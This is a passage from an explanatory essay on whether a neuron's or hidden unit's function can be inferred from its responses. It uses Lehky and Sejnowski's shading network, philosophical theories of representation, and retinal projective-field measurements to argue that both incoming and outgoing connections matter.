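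Units A and B have the same incoming weights and the same bias, so their activities are equal for every image. Both connect to four output units, which represent convex and concave surfaces at 30° and 120°. In that order, A's outgoing weights are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and B's are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Each output unit has a bias of −1.

When an image gives both twins an activity of 0.8, each adds 0.8 times its outgoing weight to the total input of each output unit. The last three columns of the table show the output activities after the sigmoid.

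| Output unit | A adds | B adds | Both present | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, convex | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 30°, concave | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 120°, convex | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 120°, concave | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Without A, the outputs are the same at 30° and 120°, so the network no longer indicates the orientation. Without B, the outputs are the same for convex and concave surfaces, so the network no longer indicates the sign of the curvature. Recording the units' responses could not reveal this difference, because A and B always respond identically.

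If A and B responded identically, further training would make them differ, because different errors would reach them through their outgoing weights. But a physiologist can test only a limited set of stimuli, and the same problem arises if two units respond alike to those.

### One unit with two functions

One can also merge the twins. If *s* is their shared activity and *a* and *b* are their weights to a given output unit, then

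*a*·*s* + *b*·*s* = (*a* + *b*)·*s*

A single unit C with the same incoming weights, and with outgoing weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3, can therefore replace A and B. When its activity is 0.8, it adds 2.4, 0.8, −0.8 and −2.4, which are the sums of what A and B added. The network gives the same output as before for every image.

Unit C favours 30° over 120° and convex over concave, so it does what A and B did separately. A unit may therefore have more than one function, and there is more than one way to list those functions. For example, one could split C into a unit with weights of 3, 0, 0 and −3 and another with weights of 0, 1, −1 and 0. The first contrasts a convex surface at 30° with a concave one at 120°, and the second contrasts the other two combinations. The network's behaviour is again unchanged.

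Sejnowski and colleagues expected something similar in the cortex. They suggested that the same simple cell could help detect edges in one circuit and compute curvature in another, if it sends signals to both. They also described neurons in the housefly that detect motion but also process local patterns. They remarked that an engineer might have designed a system that extracted pure velocity first.

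### Opposite responses in equivalent networks

The rule also fails in the other direction, since two units can respond best to opposite stimuli and still make the same contribution. This follows from a symmetry of the sigmoid, the same one that made the negated weights in some training runs unimportant. If *E* is a unit's total input and *s*(*E*) its activity, then

*s*(−*E*) = 1 / (1 + e^*E*) = 1 − *s*(*E*)

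Reversing the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias turns its activity from *s* into 1 − *s*. Suppose its weight to an output unit is *v*, so that it used to add *vs*. With that weight reversed as well, it adds

−*v*(1 − *s*) = *vs* − *v*

The only difference is the constant −*v*, and one can cancel it by adding *v* to the output unit's bias.

Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2 from an on-centre input unit high in the image, a weight of −2 from one low in the image, and a bias of −0.4. Its weight to the output unit is 3, and the output unit's bias is −1. An image bright at the top gives the two input units activities of 0.9 and 0.2, and an image bright at the bottom gives them 0.2 and 0.9.

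| | Bright at the top | Bright at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden unit's activity | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Total input to the output unit | 1.19 | −0.57 |
| Reversed hidden unit's activity | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Total input to the output unit | 1.19 | −0.57 |

Swapping the original unit for the reversed one does not change the network's output for any image. Yet a physiologist would report that the original responds most strongly to light above dark and the reversed one to dark above light. By the inference rule, they would be detectors of two different kinds of edge. Each of the 27 hidden units can be reversed or left alone, so 2²⁷ versions of the shading network, about 134 million, behave identically.

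The symmetry applies less well to living neurons. A reversed neuron would fire rapidly whenever its preferred stimulus was absent, which would use energy. Most neurons are also either excitatory or inhibitory, so they cannot reverse the sign of their effects. Merging twins does not require this symmetry, since it works for any two cells that always fire together and whose effects on later cells add up.

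### Responses and incoming connections

In the cortex, recordings of a cell's responses can leave even its incoming connections uncertain.

Besides Hubel and Wiesel's row of excitatory geniculate cells, Sejnowski and colleagues describe other circuits that could give a simple cell its preferred orientation. In one, cortical cells with no preferred orientation inhibit the simple cell whenever a line is at the wrong angle. In another, cells that prefer the perpendicular orientation inhibit it. A third, which they call "eclectic", combines Hubel and Wiesel's row with inhibition from cells that prefer similar orientations and cells that prefer the perpendicular one.

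Drugs that block inhibition in the cortex make some cells partly lose their orientation preference, an effect that is hard to explain by excitation alone. But in 1988, about 25 years after Hubel and Wiesel's paper, nobody had settled which proposed circuit was correct. If a cell's responses are not enough to identify the connections that produce them, there is even less reason to expect them to show what the cell's signals do afterwards.

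### Three conclusions of different strength

It is easy to slide from the network's result to a much larger claim about the brain. At least three conclusions need separating:

- A cell's responses alone do not prove what its function is.
- A cell's responses are no evidence of its function.
- The cells in the cortex that respond to edges do not detect edges.

The network supports only the first. For that conclusion a single counterexample is enough, and the network provides one.

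The second claim is false even for the network. If a unit's receptive field is perfectly round, for example, we can rule out a role in signalling orientation without looking at its outgoing weights. More generally, a unit can only pass on differences in its input that affect its activity.

How much a cell's preference for edges reveals about its function depends on how common that preference is among cells with other functions. Suppose that, before recording from a cell, we think there is a 30 per cent chance that its function is to detect boundaries. Suppose also that 95 per cent of boundary-detecting cells respond best to edges. The recording then shows that this cell also responds best to edges.

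| Share of other cells that also respond best to edges | Chance that this cell detects boundaries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the last row, the physiologist has learned nothing about the cell's function from the recording. The shading network is a reason to favor the lower rows, because it shows that cells with a different function could have the same preference. Olshausen and Field's model is another, because it develops similar receptive fields although it only describes photographs. Neither model shows which row is correct for the cortex.

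Churchland and Sejnowski's word "untenable" is therefore right if the rule is supposed to work like a proof, but too strong if it is a rough guide that other evidence can overturn. They are more careful when they write that a preference for bars and edges does "not necessarily mean" that a cell detects them, and that the cell might instead deal with curvature, texture or some other property of surfaces.

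The network cannot establish the third conclusion, because that conclusion is about the cortex. It also conflicts with the possibility that one cell has several functions. Even if physiologists proved that simple cells help the brain estimate curvature, the same cells could still help it find boundaries.

### Is an artificial network a fair counterexample?

Many neuroscientists in the late 1980s doubted that networks trained by back-propagation had much to do with the brain. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) judged most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects", though he granted that some of the new algorithms had remarkable properties and seemed to offer a fresh way to study how the brain computes. His references include Lehky and Sejnowski's 1988 paper.

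This objection is a serious problem for the conclusion that simple cells compute curvature, though not necessarily for other conclusions. The hidden units resemble simple cells in their responses to bars, but the network leaves out much of the circuitry around a real simple cell, as its designers acknowledged.

The objection weakens the first conclusion much less. The rule that infers function from responses has no condition on how a cell acquired its connections. It also fails for the twin units, whose weights are set by hand rather than learned. A defender of the rule could restrict it to living neurons, but would then have to explain why their responses are a reliable guide to function. Living neurons are more complicated than the units in a network, but that does not obviously make them easier to interpret.

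Another objection is that the designers rigged the case. They kept object boundaries out of the training images, so the hidden units could not become boundary detectors, whereas a cat's visual cortex develops in a world full of objects.

The designers ruled out in advance that the hidden units were detecting outlines by leaving boundaries out of the images, and the counterexample depends on that choice. If the images had contained outlines, one could have said that the hidden units detected them and that the rest of the network used them to work out the shape.

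The shape-from-shading network cannot show what oriented units do when information about both curvature and boundaries is available. One could find out by training a network on pictures of whole objects, with one set of output units for curvature and another for boundaries. If the same hidden units had strong connections to both sets, and removing them damaged both outputs, the network would be a working example of oriented units with two functions. If separate groups of hidden units formed, one could check whether tests with bars of light could distinguish them. Lehky and Sejnowski did neither experiment.

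Edge-preferring cells in the cortex could have other functions, but that possibility alone does not make it likely that they do. Sejnowski and colleagues made much the same point. In their view, building a network with the right response properties can generate hypotheses and rule some out, but it cannot prove that the brain solves the problem in the same way.

Nobody designed the network's units to look like simple cells while doing something else, and the resemblance appeared each time the researchers repeated the training. This makes the counterexample harder to dismiss as a fluke, although the researchers' choice of centre-surround inputs and smooth images probably contributed to the resemblance. Finding out how often such cases occur in the brain would require studying the brain itself.

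### A wider attack on the receptive field

In all of these arguments, a cell has a definite receptive field, and the question is what one can infer from it. Four years after the full account of the network appeared, Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski questioned in *A Critique of Pure Vision* whether a cell's receptive field is that fixed.

They criticized a picture of vision that they called the Theory of Pure Vision, and they admitted that their description of it was a caricature. In this picture, the visual system builds a complete replica of the scene in front of the eyes. Processing moves up through a hierarchy of stages, each extracting more specific features than the last. Higher stages depend on lower ones, but not the reverse. They grouped this theory with what they called the Doctrine of the Receptive Field. They said both had been "enormously fruitful" and asked whether research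 had outgrown them.

If signals only travel upwards, what a cell early in the pathway does should depend only on the light falling on its patch of the retina. Churchland and colleagues collected findings that do not fit this:

- The position of the eyes affects some neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus and the primary visual cortex.
- After the eyes begin to jump to a new target, spontaneous activity in the primary visual cortex falls for about 200 milliseconds.
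- A few cells in the primary visual cortex, and more in the next area, V2, respond more strongly to a target if the animal is about to look at it.
- Touch can alter how cells in V4 respond to something the animal sees.

The anatomy allows for such effects. In the cat, connections from the primary visual cortex back to the geniculate nucleus outnumber the forward ones by about ten to one. The shading network's input units, loosely modelled on geniculate cells, were fixed filters that received no feedback.

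The most dramatic evidence came from two people with a squint in which one eye turns outward when they look into the distance. Vilayanur Ramachandran and his co-workers used a flash to give each eye an afterimage of a vertical slit, one above the other. An afterimage stays at the same place on the retina. When the patients converged their eyes within arm's length, the slits lined up. When they looked at a distant wall and the squinting eye turned outward, its slit appeared to move several degrees outward. Two people without a squint saw no such shift, even when one eye was gently pushed aside.

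So the same points on the retina came to represent different places as the eye turned. Churchland and colleagues argued that the correction must happen very early, before the brain combines the signals from the two eyes. If so, textbook assumptions about receptive fields would need rethinking. But the experiment was unpublished and involved only two patients, and nobody recorded from their neurons. Churchland and colleagues described the phenomenon as poorly studied.

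Another example is the hollow mask, which looks like an ordinary face with its nose sticking out when seen from the inside a few metres away. In an unpublished experiment, people backed away from two hollow masks, one upright and one upside down. At half a metre, both looked hollow. At about one metre, the upright mask usually looked convex, but the upside-down one still looked hollow until people were 1.5 to 2 metres away. Churchland and colleagues concluded that recognising a face can override shading. Turning a mask upside down also changes where its light and dark parts lie, so recognition may not be the whole explanation.

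The shading network cannot model such an influence because it has no information about what the object is. *A Critique of Pure Vision* lists finding the principal curvatures implied by shading among the problems that the orthodox theory assigns to early vision. In this respect Sejnowski's own network belonged to the approach he was now criticising, though the paper does not cite the network. The network can still be a counterexample to the inference rule without being a good model of how people see shape. The paper's criticism further weakens the rule, because a receptive field mapped in an anaesthetised animal with motionless eyes may not even describe how the cell responds in normal life.

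One finding in the 1994 paper favours the older view of edge cells. Neurons in V2, and some orientation-selective cells in the primary visual cortex, respond to illusory contours, the borders people see where a shape seems to cover its background although the light does not change there. Churchland and colleagues took this as a possible sign of feedback from higher areas. But a cell that responds to these perceived borders is a better candidate for a boundary detector than one that responds to any bar of light. This too is evidence from responses, so it cannot show what later cells do with the signal.

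The paper also gives a reason to look beyond perception for a visual cell's function. In the cat, 25 cortical areas send connections to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. They include areas 17 and 18, which are among the first stages of visual processing in the cortex. Some of the signals from these areas may therefore help move the eyes before any later area has identified what the animal is looking at. Churchland and colleagues wrote of such anatomical data that "we do not really know what it all means". The studies traced connections between whole areas and did not establish what any single cell contributes to the colliculus.

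## How far outgoing connections settle a unit's function

Lehky and Sejnowski could interpret the hidden units' outgoing weights because they had decided in advance what each of the 24 output units represented. Without those labels, each hidden unit's outgoing weights would be only a list of 24 positive and negative numbers, with nothing to connect them to orientation or curvature.

Recovering the output units' labels from the stimuli that drive them best would rely on the same inference that failed for the hidden units. In tests with bars of light, the output units looked like complex cells. Looking at outgoing connections would not help either, because the output units have none.

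This problem recurs at every stage in the cortex, or in an artificial network with many layers. A unit sends signals to units whose functions are not yet known, and those units send signals to still others. Churchland and Sejnowski describe the first step of this regress in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, where they write that in a real nervous system one can infer the projective field only indirectly, by examining the next stage of processing. The chain has to end at something other than another unit that needs interpreting.

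### Where the chain could end

One possible end is behaviour. A motor neuron's signals make a muscle contract, and no further neuron has to interpret the contraction. *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code* (deCharms and Zador, 2000) defines the function of a neural signal as its effect on cognitive processes and the resulting behaviour, and gives the example of spikes that trigger an eye blink. This definition works well for a short reflex but is harder to apply to a cell in the primary visual cortex, whose signals pass through many stages and may affect much of what an animal does with its eyes open.

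In the shading network, the chain ends at the training target, the activity that the designers had calculated for each output unit. But a target can fit more than one description. The training surfaces included no saddles, so the smaller curvature always had the same sign as the average of the two curvatures. The training images therefore give no reason to describe the top two rows of output units as distinguishing the sign of the smaller curvature rather than the sign of the average. A saddle with curvatures of 2 and −1 would separate the two descriptions, since its smaller curvature is negative and its average is positive.

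For an animal, evolutionary history could take the place of a training target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories in which the content of a mental representation depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. These functions are usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected the systems for. Churchland and Sejnowski similarly expect a theory of neural representation to draw on the evolution and development of nervous systems, which represent only what a species needs for its way of life. Evolutionary history can distinguish a function from a side effect when behaviour alone cannot. A blink protects the eye and also briefly interrupts vision, but only the protection explains why the reflex exists. However, nobody has a record of what selection favoured in a particular type of cortical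 cell.

The regress could also end with an observer, who picks whichever description is useful. But two observers with different purposes could then assign different functions to the same unit, and neither would be wrong.

These possible ends may well conflict in the cortex, but they hardly do in the shading network, because the same people chose its training target and described its outputs.

### What outgoing weights leave out

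Even if the labels of the next layer are settled, a unit's outgoing weights do not determine its function. They show how the unit would change the next layer if it were active, but they do not show when it is active.

Three hypothetical hidden units, P, Q and R, each have a weight of 2 to the convex outputs and −2 to the concave ones. P has an activity of 0.9 for a bump and 0.1 for a dent. Q has the reverse. R has incoming weights of zero, so its activity is always 0.5.

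| Hidden unit | Adds to each convex output for a bump | Adds to each convex output for a dent |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| R | 1 | 1 |

P helps the network tell bumps from dents. Q favours the convex outputs when the surface is a dent, so by itself it makes the answer worse. R adds the same amount for every image, so a change of bias could replace it. Someone who looked only at the outgoing weights would call all three convexity detectors.

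Lehky and Sejnowski's claim allows for this, since the subtitle of their 1988 paper attributes function to both receptive and projective fields. Churchland and Sejnowski's wording two years later is less consistent. They first write that a unit's function becomes clear only when one "also" examines its outputs, which implies that the receptive field still matters. In the next sentence, they write that the projective field "provides the information needed to interpret the unit's computational role". Read alone, that could mean that outgoing connections settle a unit's function. P, Q and R show that they don't, so the claim to defend is the one about both fields.

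### Projective fields beyond one layer

Lehky and Sejnowski's list of outgoing weights covers only the next layer. To extend the idea, one can ask how much the activity of a later unit would change if one raised a unit's activity slightly and left the image alone. In calculus, this is a derivative. For a direct connection from unit *i* to unit *k* in a network of sigmoid units, it is

∂*s*ₖ/∂*s*ᵢ = *w*ₖᵢ *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)

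The factor *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ) is the slope of the receiving unit's sigmoid. It is 0.25 when that unit's activity is 0.5 and close to zero when the activity is near 0 or 1. With a weight of 2, the derivative is 0.5 if the receiving unit's total input is 0, but about 0.035 if the total is −4. The size of the effect therefore depends on the image, even in a network with one hidden layer. The effect always has the same sign as the weight because the slope is always positive.

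With another layer in between, unit *i* affects a later unit *m* along several paths. One multiplies the weights and slopes along each path and adds up the results:

∂*s*ₘ/∂*s*ᵢ = *s*ₘ(1 − *s*ₘ) Σₖ *w*ₘₖ *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ) *w*ₖᵢ

Back-propagation uses the same products of weights and slopes to work out how each hidden unit affects the error.

Even the sign of a unit's effect on the output can now change. Suppose unit H excites two units, A and B, with a weight of 2 to each. A excites an output unit with a weight of 2, and B inhibits it with a weight of −2. The output unit has no bias. A and B also receive input from the image through other connections, and the table gives their total inputs, including H's signal.

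| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total input to A | 0 | −4 |
| Total input to B | −4 | 0 |
| Effect through A, before the output's own slope | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Effect through B, before the output's own slope | −0.07 | −1.00 |
| Slope of the output unit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Derivative of the output with respect to H | 0.19 | −0.19 |

For image 1, B is almost silent and barely responds to H, so H excites the output through A. For image 2, with the same weights, A is almost silent and H inhibits the output through B. Averaging the two effects would give zero and hide H's influence on the output. In a deeper network, a unit therefore has a projective field for each input, and there may be no single grid to draw like the ones in Sejnowski and Lehky's diagram. The effects of living neurons also vary with the state of the circuit around them.

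The derivative also describes only small changes, so a unit can matter very little by this measure and a good deal by ablation. Suppose a unit with an activity of 1 adds 4 to an output unit whose total input is 6. The derivative is about 0.01, so the unit looks unimportant. But removing it lowers the total input to 2 and the output from 0.998 to 0.881. This drop of 0.117 is about twelve times what we would expect from the derivative.

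One can use derivatives to relate a hidden unit directly to the last layer, skipping the layers in between. This shortens the regress but doesn't end it, because the last layer still has to be labeled.

### Information and its users

The regress arises from looking downstream, and one way to avoid it is to define what a signal carries entirely by what lies upstream, as the philosopher Fred Dretske did for information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he says that a signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. The connection between the signal and the fact must also be lawful. A ringing phone carries the information that somebody has dialled its number, but not that another phone is ringing, even if the two happen to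 ring together.

On this definition, information exists whether or not anyone uses it. In one of Dretske's examples, the firing of a cluster of ganglion cells, the cells whose fibres leave the eye, carries the information that what reaches the eye contains a line, or sharp change in light. The firing carries this information whatever the cells' targets are.

Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 so that information could travel along a chain. With a lower threshold, two links with a reliability of 0.91 might each pass the information on, but the reliability from end to end could fall to about 0.83, which might be too low to count. The standard is demanding for the shading network because some images of bumps are identical to images of saddles. An output unit's activity can therefore carry the information that a surface is convex only if the receiver already knows that there are no saddles.

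A larger problem is that information does not pick out a function. Anything that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. And two units that always respond identically, like the invented twins with different outgoing weights, carry the same information but make different contributions. Dretske distinguished what a brain state means from the information it carries. In his 1983 account, the content of a belief comes from the information-carrying role that a neural structure acquired during learning. He later included a state's effects in his account. For example, a rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on has an internal state that indicates the light. Learning gives that state control over bar-pressing because of what it indicates, and the state thereby comes to represent the light.

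Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, gives priority to the users of a signal. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the "proper function" of a type of thing is, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. It need not do this often; the eye-blink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A descriptive representation is true if the condition holds that its users need in order to do their own jobs in the normal way when it guides them. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone stay dry in the normal way only if there is an umbrella in the closet.

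Millikan's example of a very simple representation is a hen's food call. Chicks come when they hear it, and the call fulfils its function of feeding them only if there is food where the hen is. So the call both describes (there is food here) and directs (come and eat). Millikan assumes that selection favoured the call only because it brought chicks to food.

The difference from an information-based account is clearest when a signal is caused by one thing and used for another. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The earth's magnetic field turns the magnets, so on a simple information-based account they indicate north. But the magnets help the bacteria by steering them away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to them, so on Millikan's account they represent the direction of water with less oxygen. Oxygen has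 no effect on the magnets, so testing what makes them turn would not reveal this.

If a similar account holds for the cortex, an edge-preferring cell could represent something about curvature for one later area and a place to look for another. This supports Lehky and Sejnowski's emphasis on where signals go. But Millikan's functions depend on history, and a wiring diagram shows only present connections. Those connections may have many effects, and the diagram does not show which effects explain why the connections are there.

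deCharms and Zador, writing for physiologists, require both sides. A neural representation in their account has content, the information it carries, and function, the effect of that information. They imagine two neurons in area MT, part of the cortex that deals with visual motion, which respond identically to every stimulus. One of them has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals to other cells. Its activity may be informative to an experimenter with an electrode, but to the animal it represents nothing.

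Even with an intact axon, a neuron may carry information that the brain doesn't use. DeCharms and Zador imagine another neuron that is finely tuned to complex sounds, but whose signals during sleep only make the animal startle at any loud noise. They argue that during sleep the neuron represents only the start of a loud noise to the animal. Its receptive field and wiring could be the same as when the animal is awake, but the effects it can have are different.

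They also suggest a way to detect use without removing anything. Suppose the responses of the two MT neurons contain independent noise. If the neuron with the axon drives the animal's behaviour, its random fluctuations will correlate more strongly with fluctuations in the behaviour than the other neuron's will. If the noise is also identical, only a perturbation, such as blocking or stimulating a neuron, can distinguish them.

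Perturbing a unit can show that a circuit needs it, but this is not enough to show that the unit represents anything. deCharms and Zador describe a hypothetical pacemaker neuron that fires ten times a second whatever the animal sees or does. A circuit needs this rhythm to pass on its signals, so silencing the neuron stops the circuit from working. Yet the neuron carries no information about the input or the output. They count it as part of the computation but not of the representation. The pacemaker still has a function in the sense that applies to the shading network's units, because it contributes to the computation.

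### One circuit, two computations

Even a complete description of a circuit's wiring and behaviour may leave open which computation it performs. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argued this in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), using the example of two electronic gates that each receive the same pair of voltages, between 0 and 10. The specific voltages are added here.

| Input voltages | Output voltages | Read with a cut-off of 5 volts | Read with a cut-off of 2.5 volts |
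|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| 7 and 1 | 4 and 8 | 1, 0 → 0, 1 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 8 and 4 | 1, 1 → 1, 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

If voltages above 5 volts count as 1, the circuit adds two binary digits, so 1 plus 1 gives 10 (two in binary). If voltages above 2.5 volts count as 1, each gate computes OR, giving 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The physical events are the same in both cases, so nothing inside the circuit determines which interpretation is correct.

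Shagrir argued that what a circuit computes depends partly on what its states represent, but only on formal features of what they represent, such as which objects belong to the same class. If the states represented round objects instead of green ones, the computation would be the same as long as the objects were grouped in the same way. He also denied that what a circuit computes depends on the observer. People can choose whether to study how part of the visual system extracts depth, but it extracts depth and does not digest food whatever they choose.

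For projective fields, this implies that tracing connections within a circuit, however completely, may never be enough to settle a unit's function. *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (2019) similarly argues that which computation a system performs depends on its context as well as its internal mechanism. But it adds that a complete computational explanation need not trace the causal interactions between the system and its context. If that is right, one can sometimes stop following the connections once one knows what task the system is part of.

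The dispute has continued. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Frances Egan treats the content of mental representations as a "gloss", a useful description of a system but not part of the computational theory itself. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, replied with the example of a gate whose output is low only when both of its inputs are low. Two touch sensors send the gate a high voltage when pressed, and a high output moves an arm. Pressing either sensor moves the arm, and it seems natural to explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. If the coding is reversed, so that pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only when both sensors are pressed, and the same gate seems to compute AND.

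Shagrir's explanation is that the voltages represent different things in the two set-ups. Egan answered in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts are enough. She argues that specifying how the gate behaves at different input voltages settles its computational description, and that saying what the voltages represent explains nothing more about its behaviour.

Egan's reply is persuasive about the arm, because one can predict every movement without mentioning representation. It is less clear that the reply settles what to call the computation, since the gate's table of voltages is the same in both set-ups and fits OR and AND equally well. The disagreement may matter less to someone trying to find a neuron's function, because on either view one has to look at how the gate connects to the sensors and to the arm. The set-ups differ on both sides of the gate, as one would expect if function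 depends on both fields.

### Could a single unit have no function of its own?

All of this assumes that single units have functions. In NETtalk, the groupings of letters and sounds were more stable across training runs than the individual hidden units were, and Churchland and Sejnowski took this to suggest that single neurons code information only relative to other neurons in small groups. If so, a single unit may not have a function apart from its group.

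A simple calculation makes the objection more precise. Suppose two hidden units have no sigmoid, so their activities are weighted sums. Activity *a* indicates orientation, activity *b* indicates convexity, and the units' weights to an output unit are 4 and 2. Now suppose we replace them with two units whose activities are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, with weights of 3 and 1. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the original pair adds 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 to the output unit's total, and the new pair adds 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The totals are equal for all values of *a* and *b*, so no test of the output could distinguish the first network, which has an orientation unit and a convexity unit, from the second, which has neither.

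The sigmoid limits this freedom in the shading network. It acts on each unit's total input separately, and one sigmoid unit generally cannot produce the sum of two units' activities, so individual units are less arbitrary. But NETtalk's hidden units also had sigmoids, and many were still hard to label simply.

A better reply is that a unit can contribute to the output without representing any single property. In the second linear network, the unit with activity *a* + *b* represents neither orientation nor convexity alone, but it adds three times its activity to the output's total, so one can calculate how removing it would change the output. Similarly, none of the eye's colour receptors identifies a colour alone, but people who lack one of the three types confuse colours that others can tell apart.

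A unit's contribution may depend on its partners, though. Suppose two units each have a weight of 4 to an output unit with a bias of −6, and each is either silent or has an activity of 1. The output is 0.002 with both silent, 0.12 with one active, and 0.88 with both active. So a unit raises the output by about 0.12 if its partner is silent and by 0.76 if its partner is active. Adding the effects measured with each unit alone would predict a combined increase of about 0.23, but together they raise the output by 0.88.

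The objection therefore rules out describing such a unit by a single label, but one can still describe what it does under stated conditions. One can also define a projective field for a group of units, as the change in later activity when the group's activity changes in a particular pattern. For small changes, this is the sum of the members' derivatives, each multiplied by the change in that member's activity. For large changes, as with the pair above, one has to activate or remove the units together to measure the effect.

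## Projective fields measured in nervous systems

Anyone who trains a network can read a hidden unit's outgoing weights directly. To measure a neuron's projective field, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activity without disturbing its neighbours and record from many of the cells its signals might reach. The effect on each cell is usually small compared with the cell's other activity, so the experimenter must also repeat the change many times and average the results. Receptive fields are much easier to measure, because one electrode and a screen are enough. In 1990, Lehky and Sejnowski thought that projective fields could not be measured with the technology of the time.

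The retina was a good place to start measuring projective fields because it still responds to light after removal from the eye, and its ganglion cells, which send its signals to the brain, lie in a thin sheet that researchers can place on a grid of electrodes. Signals travel from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells through bipolar cells, which therefore have the same position as the hidden units in the shading network. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, carry signals sideways between bipolar cells, ganglion cells and one another.

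Retinal physiologists use the term "projective field" for a cell's effect on all the ganglion cells, including effects through other cells. Lehky and Sejnowski's grids showed only direct connections, but hidden units in their network had no other route to the output.

### An amacrine cell with opposite effects near and far

In 2011, Markus Meister's laboratory published the projective field of one type of amacrine cell in the salamander retina. The researchers depolarised single amacrine cells (made the inside of the cell less negative) and measured how ganglion cells' responses to light changed.

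This amacrine cell has a small receptive field and keeps responding for as long as the light there stays dim. Its effects covered a much larger region than its receptive field, so it does more than signal darkness at one spot to the ganglion cells beside it. It influenced nearly every ganglion cell within reach of its branches, whereas other amacrine cells are more selective. Depolarising the cell made nearby ganglion cells less sensitive to light and more distant ones more sensitive, without changing the timing of their responses. The projective field therefore had a centre and a surround of opposite sign, which could not be inferred from the cell's own responses to light.

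The reversal also occurred within the receptive field of a single ganglion cell, which became less sensitive to light in one part of its field and more sensitive in another. The researchers concluded that the amacrine cell acts one step before the ganglion cell, on the terminals of the bipolar cells that supply different parts of the ganglion cell's field. If it had acted on the ganglion cell as a whole, sensitivity should have changed in the same direction everywhere.

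They suggested that such a cell could help with predictive coding. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the retina can send fewer signals by transmitting mainly what cannot be predicted from a point's surroundings. The measured pattern fits this idea but does not establish it, because an antagonistic surround could serve other purposes.

Later experimenters controlled 11 amacrine cells that respond to dimming in the salamander retina, recorded from 153 ganglion cells, and found a wider range of effects. Some amacrine cells contributed part of the visual pattern that a ganglion cell responds to on average. Others changed a ganglion cell's threshold or gain, or reversed the polarity of its response to part of its input. Amacrine cells with simple, linear responses to light could still affect several features of a single ganglion cell's response in different ways,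 so a cell's effects can be complex even when its receptive field is simple.

### The spread of signals from one bipolar cell

In *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells and Its Modulation by Visual Context*, Asari and Meister (2014) measured the projective fields of bipolar cells, which lie in the retina's middle layer. They inserted a sharp electrode into one bipolar cell of an isolated salamander retina and injected current for a second at a time, alternately depolarising the cell and hyperpolarising it (making its inside more negative). Meanwhile, an array of electrodes recorded the spikes of many ganglion cells.

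For each pair of cells, they calculated

projection strength = (r₊ − r₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where r₊ is the ganglion cell's average firing rate while the bipolar cell was depolarised, r₋ is the rate while it was hyperpolarised, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of those rates across trials. If a ganglion cell fires 12 spikes a second in the first condition and 4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, the strength is 2. A negative value means that the ganglion cell did the opposite of the bipolar cell. Like an outgoing weight, the number has a sign and a size, but it measures an effect and not a connection.

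Asari and Meister defined the diameter of each field as twice the standard deviation of a bell curve fitted to it. They inserted their electrodes into cells without seeing them, so they also hit some amacrine cells.

| Cell type | Number of cells | Receptive field (mm) | Projective field (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 66 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Amacrine | 7 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Ganglion | 4,236 | 0.24 | – |

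A bipolar cell's effects therefore covered about seven times the area of its receptive field. The cell affected only about half of the ganglion cells right next to it, and it could excite one ganglion cell while suppressing another at the same distance. Ganglion cell responses peaked between about 10 milliseconds and about a second after the current started.

None of the seven amacrine cells significantly excited a ganglion cell, although Meister's laboratory had earlier found an amacrine type that made distant ganglion cells more sensitive. The results may not conflict, because the 2014 measurement counted spikes that the injected current added or removed, and a ganglion cell can become more sensitive to light without firing more when no light pattern is present. The seven cells may also have belonged to other amacrine types.

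### Direct and indirect effects

Bipolar cells excite the cells they contact, so when a ganglion cell fired more after the experimenters hyperpolarised a bipolar cell, the signal must have passed through an inhibitory amacrine cell. Some bipolar cells also excited ganglion cells more than a millimetre away. This suggests an indirect route too, because the branches of a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell can meet only if the cells are within about 0.35 millimetres of each other.

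Asari and Meister looked for the indirect routes by blocking inhibition with drugs, in tests with 10 bipolar cells and 283 ganglion cells. The suppressive effects disappeared, as expected, and the excitatory ones became stronger. Many ganglion cells that had seemed unaffected by a bipolar cell now responded to it. So a route from one cell to another can exist without a measurable effect, because inhibition cancels it or keeps it below threshold. The excitatory effects did not extend any farther than before, so chains of amacrine cells inhibiting one another could not be the cause of their long reach.

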